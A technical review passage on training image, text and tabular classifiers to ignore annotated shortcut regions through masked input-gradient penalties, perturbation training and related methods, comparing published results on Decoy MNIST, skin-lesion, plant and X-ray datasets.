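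The difference may matter less in practice than it appears to in the table. Ross and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability alone, which matches the loss gradient, up to sign, whenever the prediction is right. They found the two versions comparable, though the summed one was slightly more stable. They may be comparable because the loss gradient is large early in training, when the network's predictions are still uncertain, so the penalty can discourage the shortcut before that gradient shrinks.

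Suppose both inputs equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other in every training example. A model needs $w_1 + w_2 = 2.2$ to be 90% confident, and any split between the two weights fits the training data equally well. If the mask marks the second input, an equal split gives a penalty of about 0.77, while putting all the weight on the first input gives zero, so the penalty favors the model that ignores the second input. If the second input later takes the wrong sign, the equal split gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and the model that ignores that input still gives it 0.9.

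### How strong should the penalty be?

Researchers normally choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by comparing accuracy on validation data. This can fail here because validation data from the same source usually contain the same shortcut.

Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty term are roughly equal in size. In the example with weights $(1, 3)$, the cross-entropy at $p = 0.9$ is 0.105 and the penalty is 5.76, so a $\lambda_1$ of about 0.02 would balance them. Their networks had much smaller gradients, and most of their experiments used $\lambda_1 = 1000$.

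In their tests, this balance coincided with the highest test accuracy, and changing $\lambda_1$ by a factor of ten made little difference. A far larger $\lambda_1$ made the cross-entropy negligible, and the network did no better than random guessing. The advice is a rule of thumb based on a few small datasets, but it doesn't require any data without the shortcut.

### Switching between two rules

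All the original experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 neurons. The simplest dataset consisted of 5×5-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels were all the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so a network could classify the images by either rule alone.

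Without masks, networks trained from many random starting points always learned the corner rule and never the equally accurate top-row rule. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the networks learned the top-row rule. As the penalty or the number of annotated examples grew, the largest gradient entries moved gradually from the corners to the top row, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of both rules.

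A complete switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50, or 0.2%, if every training batch included them. With 256 examples per batch, random sampling would leave about half of the batches without any of those 50, and those training steps would have no penalty.

Masks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. When the mask marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy on small datasets. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways while four corners can match in only four. Removing a shortcut may therefore increase the amount of data a network needs to learn the intended rule.

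### Tests on text, tables and digits

The text test used messages from two internet newsgroups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. The network took 5,000 word frequencies as input and reached 94% accuracy. This test used no masks and only checked whether gradients give sensible explanations. Gradients and LIME picked out the same words in a message and gave them similar weights. Some of these words made sense, such as "church" for Christianity, but others did not, such as "13" for Christianity and "edu" for atheism.

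Ross and colleagues built a tabular dataset with a known shortcut by joining two unrelated datasets. Each of the 100 examples combined 30 measurements of a breast tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, and the species of iris always matched the tumour's class. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data was 92%, but it fell to 81% without the flower measurements. With the flower measurements masked during training, accuracy was almost exactly the same whether or not the test data included them.

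This dataset also provided a check on the explanations. The drop in accuracy shows that the unmasked network relied on the flower inputs. Its gradients were large for those inputs, but LIME identified only one important input, a tumour measurement.

Decoy MNIST adds a shortcut to the MNIST digits. Every image has a 4×4-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the square encodes the digit $y$ as

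$$\text{shade} = 255 - 25y$$

so a 0 comes with a white square (255) and a 9 with a dark grey one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. The digit itself is still there in both, so a network that reads it will do well on either set.

On ordinary MNIST, the network had 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST without masks, training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. In one case, the network misclassified a 7 as a 3, and its gradient was large on the square in the corner. Masking the squares during training restored test accuracy to its level on ordinary MNIST.

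The network trained without masks scored 55%, so it had learned something about the digits as well, since a network that read only the squares would get about 10%. The penalty therefore had to make the network rely less on the squares and more on the digits, both of which it was already using. The results compare no masks with a full set of masks, so they don't show how test accuracy on Decoy MNIST changes with the share of annotated images.

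These conditions favour a mask because the shortcut occupies a few known inputs and never overlaps the digit. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, by contrast, the clues to the hospital were spread over most of the picture. Overwriting each square with a random shade during training would also be easy and would remove the shortcut without a gradient penalty, but the experiments don't include that comparison. Ross and colleagues object that such alterations require special rules for each kind of data, an objection that is more persuasive for medical scans than for grey squares. Six years later, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) observed that tests of this kind of training had still mostly used simple or synthetic data.

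### Finding other explanations without masks

Often nobody has marked the irrelevant inputs, or nobody knows which they are. Ross and colleagues' answer was to generate masks from the network's own gradients and train a series of networks that rely on different evidence. They call the procedure "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network with no mask.
2. Compute its input gradient at every training example, and mark the entries that are at least a fraction $c$ as large as the largest one.
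3. Train a new network with the masked gradient penalty on those entries.
4. Add the new network's largest gradient entries to the mask, and repeat.

If $M_c$ is the operation that marks the large entries and $f_i$ is the network from round $i$, the mask for the next round is

$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup M_c\left[\nabla_x f_i\right], \qquad A_0 = 0$$

With $c = 0.67$, a gradient of (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1) would add the first two inputs to the mask. In the experiments, this cutoff usually marked 2% to 5% of the entries. The search stops when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then inspects the networks and picks the one whose explanations make the most sense, perhaps starting with examples on which the networks disagree. The number of accurate networks also roughly indicates how much redundant evidence the data contain.

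On the coloured images, the search found the corner rule, then the top-row rule, and then nothing useful. The last network had noisy gradients, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Its penalty was a thousand times stronger than the previous network's, and that alone could have ruined its accuracy, so Ross and colleagues relied more on the change in the gradients.

On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the accuracy of ordinary MNIST. In later rounds, the gradients often showed that lengthening a digit's distinctive strokes would make that digit more likely, but some of the last networks used the grey squares again. On the combined tumour and flower data, later networks relied less on the flowers and did better without them. On the newsgroups, the most important words changed from round to round and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

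The search worked on Decoy MNIST because the shortcut had the largest gradients, so the first mask happened to cover it. If the first network had relied on the digit, the search would have pushed the next network towards the squares. Nothing in the training data shows which network is better. Ross and colleagues could tell from test images with random squares, but a hospital with only its own X-rays would have to rely on an expert to judge the gradients.

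The search can also fail to find rules that exist. Ross gives an example with two inputs that are both positive for one class and both negative for the other. Either input alone is enough to tell the classes apart, so the search should find two different networks. But the first network tends to use both inputs about equally, and the mask then covers both. The next network is penalized on its whole gradient, which does not push it to use one input over the other.

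Ross's solution is to train the networks together and penalise the similarity of their gradients:

$$\sum_a L(\theta_a) + \sum_{a<b} \cos^2\left(\nabla_x f_a, \nabla_x f_b\right)$$

Because the cosine is squared, perpendicular gradients give the lowest penalty. In the two-input example, a linear classifier that gets every possible example right can't have a negative weight. Two such classifiers have perpendicular gradients only if each uses a different input. Training two networks together did produce one vertical decision boundary and one horizontal one.

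*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) develops this into a general method for learning several rules at once. The number of rules can't exceed the number of inputs, because a space with $D$ dimensions has at most $D$ mutually perpendicular directions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later method that uses the same squared cosine to make a group of models rely on different evidence.

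Two image networks with perpendicular input gradients can still rely on the same pixels. For example, the gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) are perpendicular, but both are nonzero only at the first two pixels. A mask over those pixels would penalise both networks, whatever the signs of their gradients. Joint training is therefore better at separating rules that one network would blend together, while the sequential search is better at moving a network away from a particular part of the image.

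## Can a network pass the penalty and still use the forbidden region?

It can, because the masked gradient penalty measures the slope only at the training examples. A function can be flat at each of them and still change a lot in between.

### A flat slope on a shortcut

Suppose a masked input $d$ is +1 for every training example of one class and −1 for every example of the other, and the network's output contains the term $\tanh(10d)$. This function rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Its slope is

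$$10\left(1-\tanh^2(10d)\right)$$

which at $d = 1$ is about $8\times10^{-8}$. The penalty squares this, so even a strength of 1,000 leaves nothing for training to act on. But moving $d$ from 1 to 0 changes the output by almost 1, and moving it to −1 changes the output by almost 2. Using summed log-probabilities, as Ross and colleagues did, doesn't help if the tanh is part of a class score, because the tiny slope still multiplies everything else.

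The table shows what happens with other weights, for the function $\tanh(wd)$:

| Weight $w$ | Slope at $d = 1$ | Change in output from $d = 1$ to $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.00000008 | 1.00 |

The slope at the training point is largest when $w$ is about 0.77. Below that value, gradient descent on the penalty shrinks the weight, as intended. Above it, the penalty falls as the weight grows, so training can lower the penalty by making the output depend more on $d$. Weight decay pushes in the opposite direction, and this matters a great deal.

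### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

People can also exploit the gap between gradient and behaviour on purpose. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images by a barely visible amount to get whatever explanation they wanted. If $h$ is the explanation map, $h^t$ the target map and $f$ the network's output, they searched for an image $x'$ near $x$ that minimised

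$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

In one example, a photo of a dog got the explanation map of a photo of a cat. The tests used a VGG-16 network and covered six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, with 100 images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. In ReLU networks the surface has kinks, where the direction changes abruptly. They showed that smoothing the kinks limits how far the gradient can turn, and that explanations computed from a smoothed copy of the network are much harder to manipulate.

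*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) changes the model and leaves the images unchanged. In its simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender (coded as ±1) and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. The weights on gender, income and tax become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, so gender looks negligible next to the other two.

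This trick would not get past a masked penalty on gender, because the gradient entry for gender is still 0.9. But the bank could replace $0.9\,x$, where $x$ is gender, with $0.9\tanh(10x)$. Every applicant would get practically the same score as before, but the gradient for gender would be less than $10^{-7}$.

Anders and colleagues trained a copy of an image network to match the original's outputs and produce a chosen gradient map. They made the maps show the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent. The masked gradient penalty has nearly the same form as their training objective. It trains the network to fit the labels and match a target gradient, which is zero in the masked region. A network that uses the region but has zero gradient there can satisfy this objective as well as one that ignores the region.

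The theory behind this is close to the manifold account of robust gradients, in which the training data don't determine a model's slope in directions that lead off the manifold. Anders and colleagues therefore proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold, which was considerably harder to manipulate. For CIFAR-10, estimating the manifold took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. Their method wouldn't catch the tanh example either, because there is no manifold between two isolated values of $d$.

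### Why the penalty needs weight decay

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that the masked gradient penalty works only when something else keeps the whole network smooth. They trained a small network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate masked. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was vertical next to every training point, as the penalty requires, but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

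They also analysed the problem with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that has a length scale for how quickly the functions vary. Even when the slope in the masked direction is exactly zero at every training point, their lower bound on how much the output changes elsewhere is proportional to the expected value of $1/\text{length}^2$. To make this small, the functions have to vary slowly everywhere. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they found that the change grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is exactly what weight decay reduces. (This second result rests on an upper bound, so it shows that small weights are enough but not that they are necessary.)

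Weight decay doesn't use the mask, so it makes the network less sensitive to the digit or the skin lesion as well as to the shortcut.

### Perturbing the masked region instead

Heo and colleagues replace the condition on the slope with a condition on the output. If a region is irrelevant, the network should still give the right answer when its contents change:

$$L(x) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa} L(x + A \odot \delta)$$

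Here $A$ is the annotation mask, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\kappa$ is the perturbation budget. This is adversarial training confined to the masked region, and the budget can be large because changes there should not affect the prediction. In the tanh example, a budget of 2 lets the attacker flip $d$ from 1 to −1, so the loss penalizes the shortcut however flat the function is at 1.

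They tried three ways of approximating the maximum. The crudest averages the loss over random noise. Another runs seven steps of PGD. The last uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each masked pixel with the interval of values it could take. It then computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could have, layer by layer. Training uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class.

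The intervals always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. If two neurons equal the same pixel, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this accumulate with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the interval version only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

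Perturbation training has its own weakness when the masked region is large. Suppose $D$ masked inputs each equal the target exactly, while one relevant input equals it plus noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to the masked inputs, the best weight on the relevant input is

$$\frac{K}{D+K}$$

With $K = 10$, this is 0.5 for ten masked inputs but only 0.01 for a thousand. The added noise averages out across a thousand inputs, so the network can keep using them. A worst-case attack that shifts all the masked inputs the same way doesn't average out, but PGD has to find it in a much larger space.

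Their final method therefore adds back the masked gradient penalty. They tested it on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image and switches sides at random. They report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup of test examples where the model does worst (here, the digit it classifies least accurately).

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.5% |
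| Masked gradient penalty | 46.2% |
| PGD in the masked region | 51.4% |
| Interval bounds in the masked region | 47.6% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% |

A stronger gradient penalty was no substitute. In a separate sweep over penalty strengths from 5 to 1,000, the masked penalty alone never exceeded 36.2%.

The combination may do so well because the masked penalty makes the gradient in the masked region small in absolute terms, while interval bounds make it small relative to the gradient in the rest of the image. With the penalty alone, the median gradient in the masked region was tiny (0.0023), but it was still 26% as large as the gradient elsewhere, so training had shrunk the gradient across almost the whole image. With interval bounds alone, the masked gradient was 6.7 but only 5% as large as the rest. The conditions were favourable,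 though, because Heo and colleagues chose their settings using validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the label, and such images are often unavailable.

The most direct evidence on whether trained networks still use a forbidden region comes from ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch beside the lesion, and no cancerous image does, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Heo and colleagues painted over the patch in benign test images with the patch's average colour.

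| Training | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.0% | 62.2% ± 17.0 |
| Interval bounds | 98.5% | 81.6% ± 16.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 99.6% | 82.5% ± 9.5 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over three runs. All three kinds of network had learned to withstand pixel changes in the patch, but all still relied on it to some extent. The interval version probably did better than PGD because it covers every combination of pixel values within the budget, while PGD trains on one bad combination at a time.

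The extra protection also takes more computing time. On ISIC, training took 2.3 times as long as standard training with the masked penalty, 3.5 times as long with the interval combination, and 7.0 times as long with the PGD combination.

### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, went back to the gradient but measured it over a neighbourhood. They call the method "robustly right for the right reasons", or R4. It penalises the largest masked gradient that any perturbation of the masked inputs can produce:

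$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \left\|A \odot \nabla_x f(x + A \odot \xi)\right\|_2$$

For $\tanh(10d)$ at $d = 1$, the largest slope in the neighbourhood depends on the neighbourhood's size. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is still only 0.002, but with $\epsilon = 1$ the neighbourhood reaches $d = 0$, where the slope is 10.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations:

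- **Sampling** tries random perturbations of the masked inputs and keeps the worst. In the example with $\epsilon = 1$, the slope exceeds 1 only when $d$ is below 0.18, so each sample has about a 9% chance of finding the problem.
- **Gradient search** adapts PGD to look for the largest change in the gradient instead of the largest loss. It can get stuck on flat ground. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, $\tanh(10)$ rounds to exactly 1, and a search starting there has no slope to follow.
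- **Certified bounds** extend interval arithmetic to the backward pass, which gives an upper limit on every entry of the gradient. In the example the limit is 10, which is correct. In a deep network it is usually too high.

Sampling and search can only underestimate the maximum slope in the neighbourhood, so a network may pass either test and still have a steep slope somewhere in it. A small certified upper bound on the slope rules this out for that image and perturbation budget.

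The published formulas for these approximations do not match the objective, because they measure only how far the gradient changes from its value at the training image. A network that adds $5d$ to its output has the same gradient everywhere, so this change would be zero. A working implementation presumably also has to penalise the gradient at the training image.

### Does bounding the gradient bound the output?

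Ghitu and colleagues justify R4 with a second-order Taylor expansion. For a perturbation $v$ of the masked inputs, with length at most $\epsilon$,

$$f(x+v) - f(x) \approx g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top} H v$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the masked gradient is never longer than $\delta^*$ in the neighbourhood, the first term is at most $\delta^*\epsilon$. They then assume that the Hessian is no larger than $\delta^*$ either, which gives

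$$|f(x+v) - f(x)| \le \delta^*\epsilon\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon\right)$$

That assumption doesn't hold in general. The function $0.001\sin(1000d)$ never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 1,000.

The argument doesn't need the Hessian. The change in output along a straight line is the average slope times the distance, so it can't exceed $\delta^*\epsilon$, which is a tighter limit than the one they derived. R4 works as intended whenever it controls the true maximum slope.

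The faulty step matters more for the comparison with Heo and colleagues. Ghitu and colleagues say that Heo's method overlooks the second-order term, but a loss that covers every perturbation in the region already includes the effect of curvature, provided the maximum is accurate. One real difference is that Heo's loss lets the output vary as long as the prediction stays right and confident, while R4 requires the output to stay nearly constant. Whether this stricter requirement helps depends on how well each approximation trains, which has to be tested by experiment.

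### How much did it help?

The experiments used six datasets, including the original Decoy MNIST with its small grey squares. Decoy DERM similarly adds coloured patches to skin images. In the plant data, the network has to classify leaves without using the nutrient solution behind them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plants |
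|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.39 ± 1.7 | 48.39 ± 0.0 | 51.66 ± 3.1 | 52.53 ± 10.0 |
| Masked gradient penalty | 85.43 ± 5.9 | 68.32 ± 8.8 | 63.00 ± 4.1 | 64.80 ± 20.6 |
| Heo's interval bounds and penalty | 88.05 ± 1.9 | 70.13 ± 5.6 | 70.91 ± 2.1 | 75.97 ± 5.1 |
| R4, sampling | 88.92 ± 1.4 | 69.47 ± 0.4 | 78.15 ± 4.5 | 66.45 ± 29.2 |
| R4, gradient search | 89.51 ± 1.2 | 70.47 ± 1.3 | 66.65 ± 1.9 | 79.20 ± 5.7 |
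| R4, certified | 94.70 ± 0.4 | 78.11 ± 4.9 | 71.52 ± 9.2 | 82.25 ± 1.1 |

On Decoy MNIST, certified R4 is clearly the best, and results hardly vary between runs. But the original penalty already achieves 63 of the 72 points that certified R4 gains over no penalty. With well-chosen weight decay, the loophole seems to lower accuracy somewhat on this dataset without making the penalty useless.

On ISIC, however, certified R4 beat Heo's combined method by only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2, which is no evidence of an improvement. The sampled version did best, although it is the crudest of the three, and gradient search did worse than Heo's method. On the plant data, the sampled version was less than two points better than the plain penalty on average, and its results varied enormously between runs. So R4 usually improves on the original penalty, but you can't tell from these results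 which version to use on a new dataset.

Ghitu and colleagues also tried a fix that needs less computation, penalising a SmoothGrad map instead of the raw gradient. It made almost no difference on Decoy MNIST (85.28%) or ISIC (64.59%).

To check that R4 suppresses the masked region and not the whole image, they measured how much the gradient could vary in each part. On Decoy MNIST without a penalty, the variation in the masked region was 1.5 times that in the rest of the image. The ratio fell to 0.57 with the masked penalty and 0.02 with certified R4. On ISIC it was about 0.84 with both methods. The masked penalty also made the ISIC network's gradient almost constant in both regions, which looks like the over-smoothing that Heo and colleagues described. The measure is somewhat biased towards certified R4, because it comes from the same kind of interval bounds that the method minimises in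 training.

### Fewer masks, and worse ones

Masks take a lot of work to draw, so Ghitu and colleagues tested what happens when most of them are missing. On Decoy MNIST, certified R4 kept its accuracy as the share of masked examples fell, and collapsed only when there were no masks. Sampled and gradient-search R4 also held up well, while the original penalty and Heo's interval training got worse quickly. When they cut the training data along with the masks, certified R4 lost less than ten points on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM. They conclude that masks for 20% of the examples can be enough.

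Weight decay changed along with the number of masks, which weakens the comparison with the older methods. Ghitu and colleagues first kept weight decay fixed, and the number of masks barely affected the accuracy of any method that used weight decay. They then reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, and the older methods fell behind. Some of that drop may come from the reduced weight decay rather than from having fewer masks. Certified R4 used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, so its result is the least confounded.

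With the original penalty on Decoy MNIST, accuracy dropped as weight decay moved away from its tuned value but hardly changed with the number of masks. This agrees with Heo and colleagues' analysis, and some of the success of earlier masked penalties may have come from weight decay.

Inaccurate masks did more harm than missing ones. Ghitu and colleagues enlarged the masks, shrank them, shifted them slightly, or moved them somewhere else entirely. Enlarging them was the most harmful, since a mask that covers part of the digit trains the network to ignore that part. Shifting or misplacing them also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Shrinking them had little effect. They advise making masks accurate before adding more. Masks also cover only the shortcuts that somebody has noticed, and Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing some shortcuts can make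 a network rely more on the others.

### Networks too large to certify

The best results in the table come from small networks. The Decoy MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. When Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, the accuracy of certified R4 fell rapidly, even though its gradients stayed stable. They attribute the scaling problem to interval errors that build up in large networks and make the training objective penalise slopes that the network doesn't have.

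They report no certified results for their two largest models, and none for Heo's interval methods on them either. One is BERT, a language model, which they trained to classify film reviews. They put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in each test review. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with no penalty, 64.7% ± 19.7 with the masked penalty, 74.0% ± 5.4 with sampled R4 and 83.0% ± 12.3 with gradient search. (For text, the search swaps one suspect word for another instead of changing pixels.)

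The other is a ResNet-18 on Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks that separate the object from misleading surroundings. The score compares how much accuracy the network keeps when noise is added to the surroundings with how much it keeps when noise is added to the object, and 100 is the best possible. It rose from 48.5 with no penalty to 51.6 with the masked penalty, 62.4 with sampled R4 and 68.5 with gradient search. Gradient search also kept the ordinary network's 99.1% accuracy, while the masked penalty lost more than three points. The comparison leaves out Heo and colleagues' PGD combination, which doesn't need interval bounds and which they had already run on a ResNet-18. For networks of this size, only the sampled and gradient-search versions of R4 are available, and both can miss a steep slope, so a low penalty still doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the masked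 region.

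## What do annotated regions achieve on real data?

Several groups have penalised explanations of the network other than the input gradient, still using a mask to mark regions that shouldn't affect the prediction. Another method drops the penalty and changes the training images instead.

### Other ways to use a mask

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output into a part due to a chosen group of inputs and a part due to everything else. The method penalizes the difference between the group's contribution to the prediction and a target, which is zero when the group is a shortcut. The contribution is computed going forwards through the network, so training needs only the usual single backward pass.

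Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. It weights each channel of that layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds the channels up and keeps the positive values. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to this layer instead of the pixels.

Shao and colleagues (2021) used influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training example would change the trained network. According to *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), their penalty multiplies the input gradient at each masked pixel by how much changing that pixel would alter the direction in which training on the example moves the parameters. The penalty needs second derivatives, which makes training slow.

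Training on counterexamples uses the marked regions without adding a penalty. Each counterexample is a copy of a training image that keeps its label, but has the marked region randomised or filled from another image of the same class. The method works for any kind of model, including those without gradients.

Schramowski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST images with the same kind of grey squares as Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without masks, 82% with one randomised copy per image and 85% with three. The input-gradient penalty also reached 85%. The penalty therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy when the shortcut is a small square that is easy to overwrite.

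### Leaves on a tell-tale background

Schramowski and colleagues also worked with a biologist on a shortcut that had not been added to the data deliberately. They placed discs of leaf from sugar beet plants, some of which had a leaf disease, on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed the discs with an ordinary colour camera and a hyperspectral one, which records many wavelengths at each pixel. A network trained on the hyperspectral images distinguished healthy from diseased samples with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes).

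Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised diseased samples by the agar, which reflected light differently under diseased leaves. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the penalty covered everything outside the leaf. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the maps now highlighted the leaf, often at visible disease spots.

The team had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background of their existing test images with a constant value for each wavelength.

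| Replacement for the background | No penalty | Grad-CAM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole training images | 50% | 82% |

The unpenalised network fell to chance in one of the two tests, while the penalised one lost 8 to 13 points. Some of that loss may come from the artificial backgrounds, which neither network had seen in training.

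The penalty was less successful on the colour photographs. No setting the team tried made the network ignore the background completely, probably because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour camera doesn't record. Masking out misleading regions works only if the rest of the image contains enough information for the task.

### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared the input-gradient penalty with the four alternatives and with HINT, which rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map covers the relevant region. They used a small convolutional network on the two decoy datasets and a VGG16 on the ISIC skin-lesion photographs with their coloured patches. The ISIC test images in this table have no patches.

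| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC | Seconds to train (Decoy MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 |
| Input gradient | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 |
| Influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 |
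| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 178 |

The input-gradient penalty, the oldest method, was the most accurate on Decoy Fashion-MNIST and within 0.3 points of the best on Decoy MNIST. Counterexamples were nearly as accurate and added the least training time. The accuracies of all the penalty methods are somewhat inflated, because Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its test accuracy on the decoy data. The input-gradient penalty was the least sensitive to the choice of strength.

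They also gave the methods faulty masks. An incomplete mask covered half of the correct region, while an unrelated one marked a small rectangle that touched neither the object nor the square. A method that really uses the mask should gain nothing from the unrelated one. These are the changes in accuracy on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, in percentage points:

| Method | Correct mask | Half mask | Unrelated mask |
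|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Contextual decomposition got two thirds of its benefit from a mask with no useful information, and nearly all of it on Decoy MNIST (17.8 of 18.2 points). Its penalty must improve the network in a way that depends little on where the mask is. Counterexamples need complete masks, since a half mask leaves half of the square in every copy. HINT did better with half of the right information than with all of it, which makes little sense and suggests that its training is unstable.

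The input-gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, which agrees with the 50 that Ross and colleagues needed on their coloured images. Counterexamples needed considerably more.

Besides accuracy, Friedrich and colleagues measured a "wrong reason" score, which is how much of the forbidden region an explanation map highlights. Methods tended to do best on the type of explanation used in their training. On Decoy MNIST, the input-gradient penalty lowered the score from 23% to 0% when the map came from input gradients, but only from 60% to 32% when it came from LIME. The Grad-CAM penalty had the lowest Grad-CAM scores on all three datasets, and on ISIC it had the lowest score with every kind of map.

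No method raised accuracy on ISIC, though most of the "wrong reason" scores fell. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the methods work even when accuracy doesn't improve. The accuracy test was weak. A network that calls every lesion with a patch benign, and judges all the others properly, loses no accuracy on images without patches. It would make a dangerous mistake on a cancerous lesion with a patch beside it, but the dataset has none.

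A second test in the same paper casts doubt on the scores. It kept the cancerous images but replaced the benign images without patches with benign images that had them. The unpenalised network's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 93.0%, a gap of 4.6 points. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score on the patches from 35% to 1%, but the gap only narrowed to 3.9 points. With the input-gradient penalty, the gap grew to 6.1 points. Images with patches might be easier to classify for other reasons, but the gap should have narrowed more if the networks had stopped using the patches.

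Rieger and colleagues reported that contextual decomposition raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 on ISIC images without patches. Leaving the images with patches out of the training set gave 0.88. The input-gradient penalty lowered AUC to 0.75 in the same comparison, but poor tuning is the more likely explanation. Limited memory had forced a small batch size and ruled out a wide search over settings, and Friedrich and colleagues saw no such drop.

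### Does a better-placed map go with better generalisation?

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested their initial assumptions that the saliency maps of a network that generalises well would highlight the right anatomy, and that correcting the maps would improve generalisation.

They built two chest X-ray tasks with a shortcut that reverses between training and testing:

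- **Hospital.** The network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source of X-rays and 10% from another, and in testing the proportions were the other way round. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two sources differ visibly.
- **View.** The network had to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the positive X-rays showed the chest from one direction (front to back or back to front), and in testing they showed it from the other. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

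They trained a ResNet-18 with several methods, using ten random seeds for each. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. Activation difference, their own method, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any change in the network's internal representation. An adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish the representations of shuffled and unshuffled images, while the classifier learns to prevent this. As a control, they trained an ordinary classifier on the shuffled images alone.

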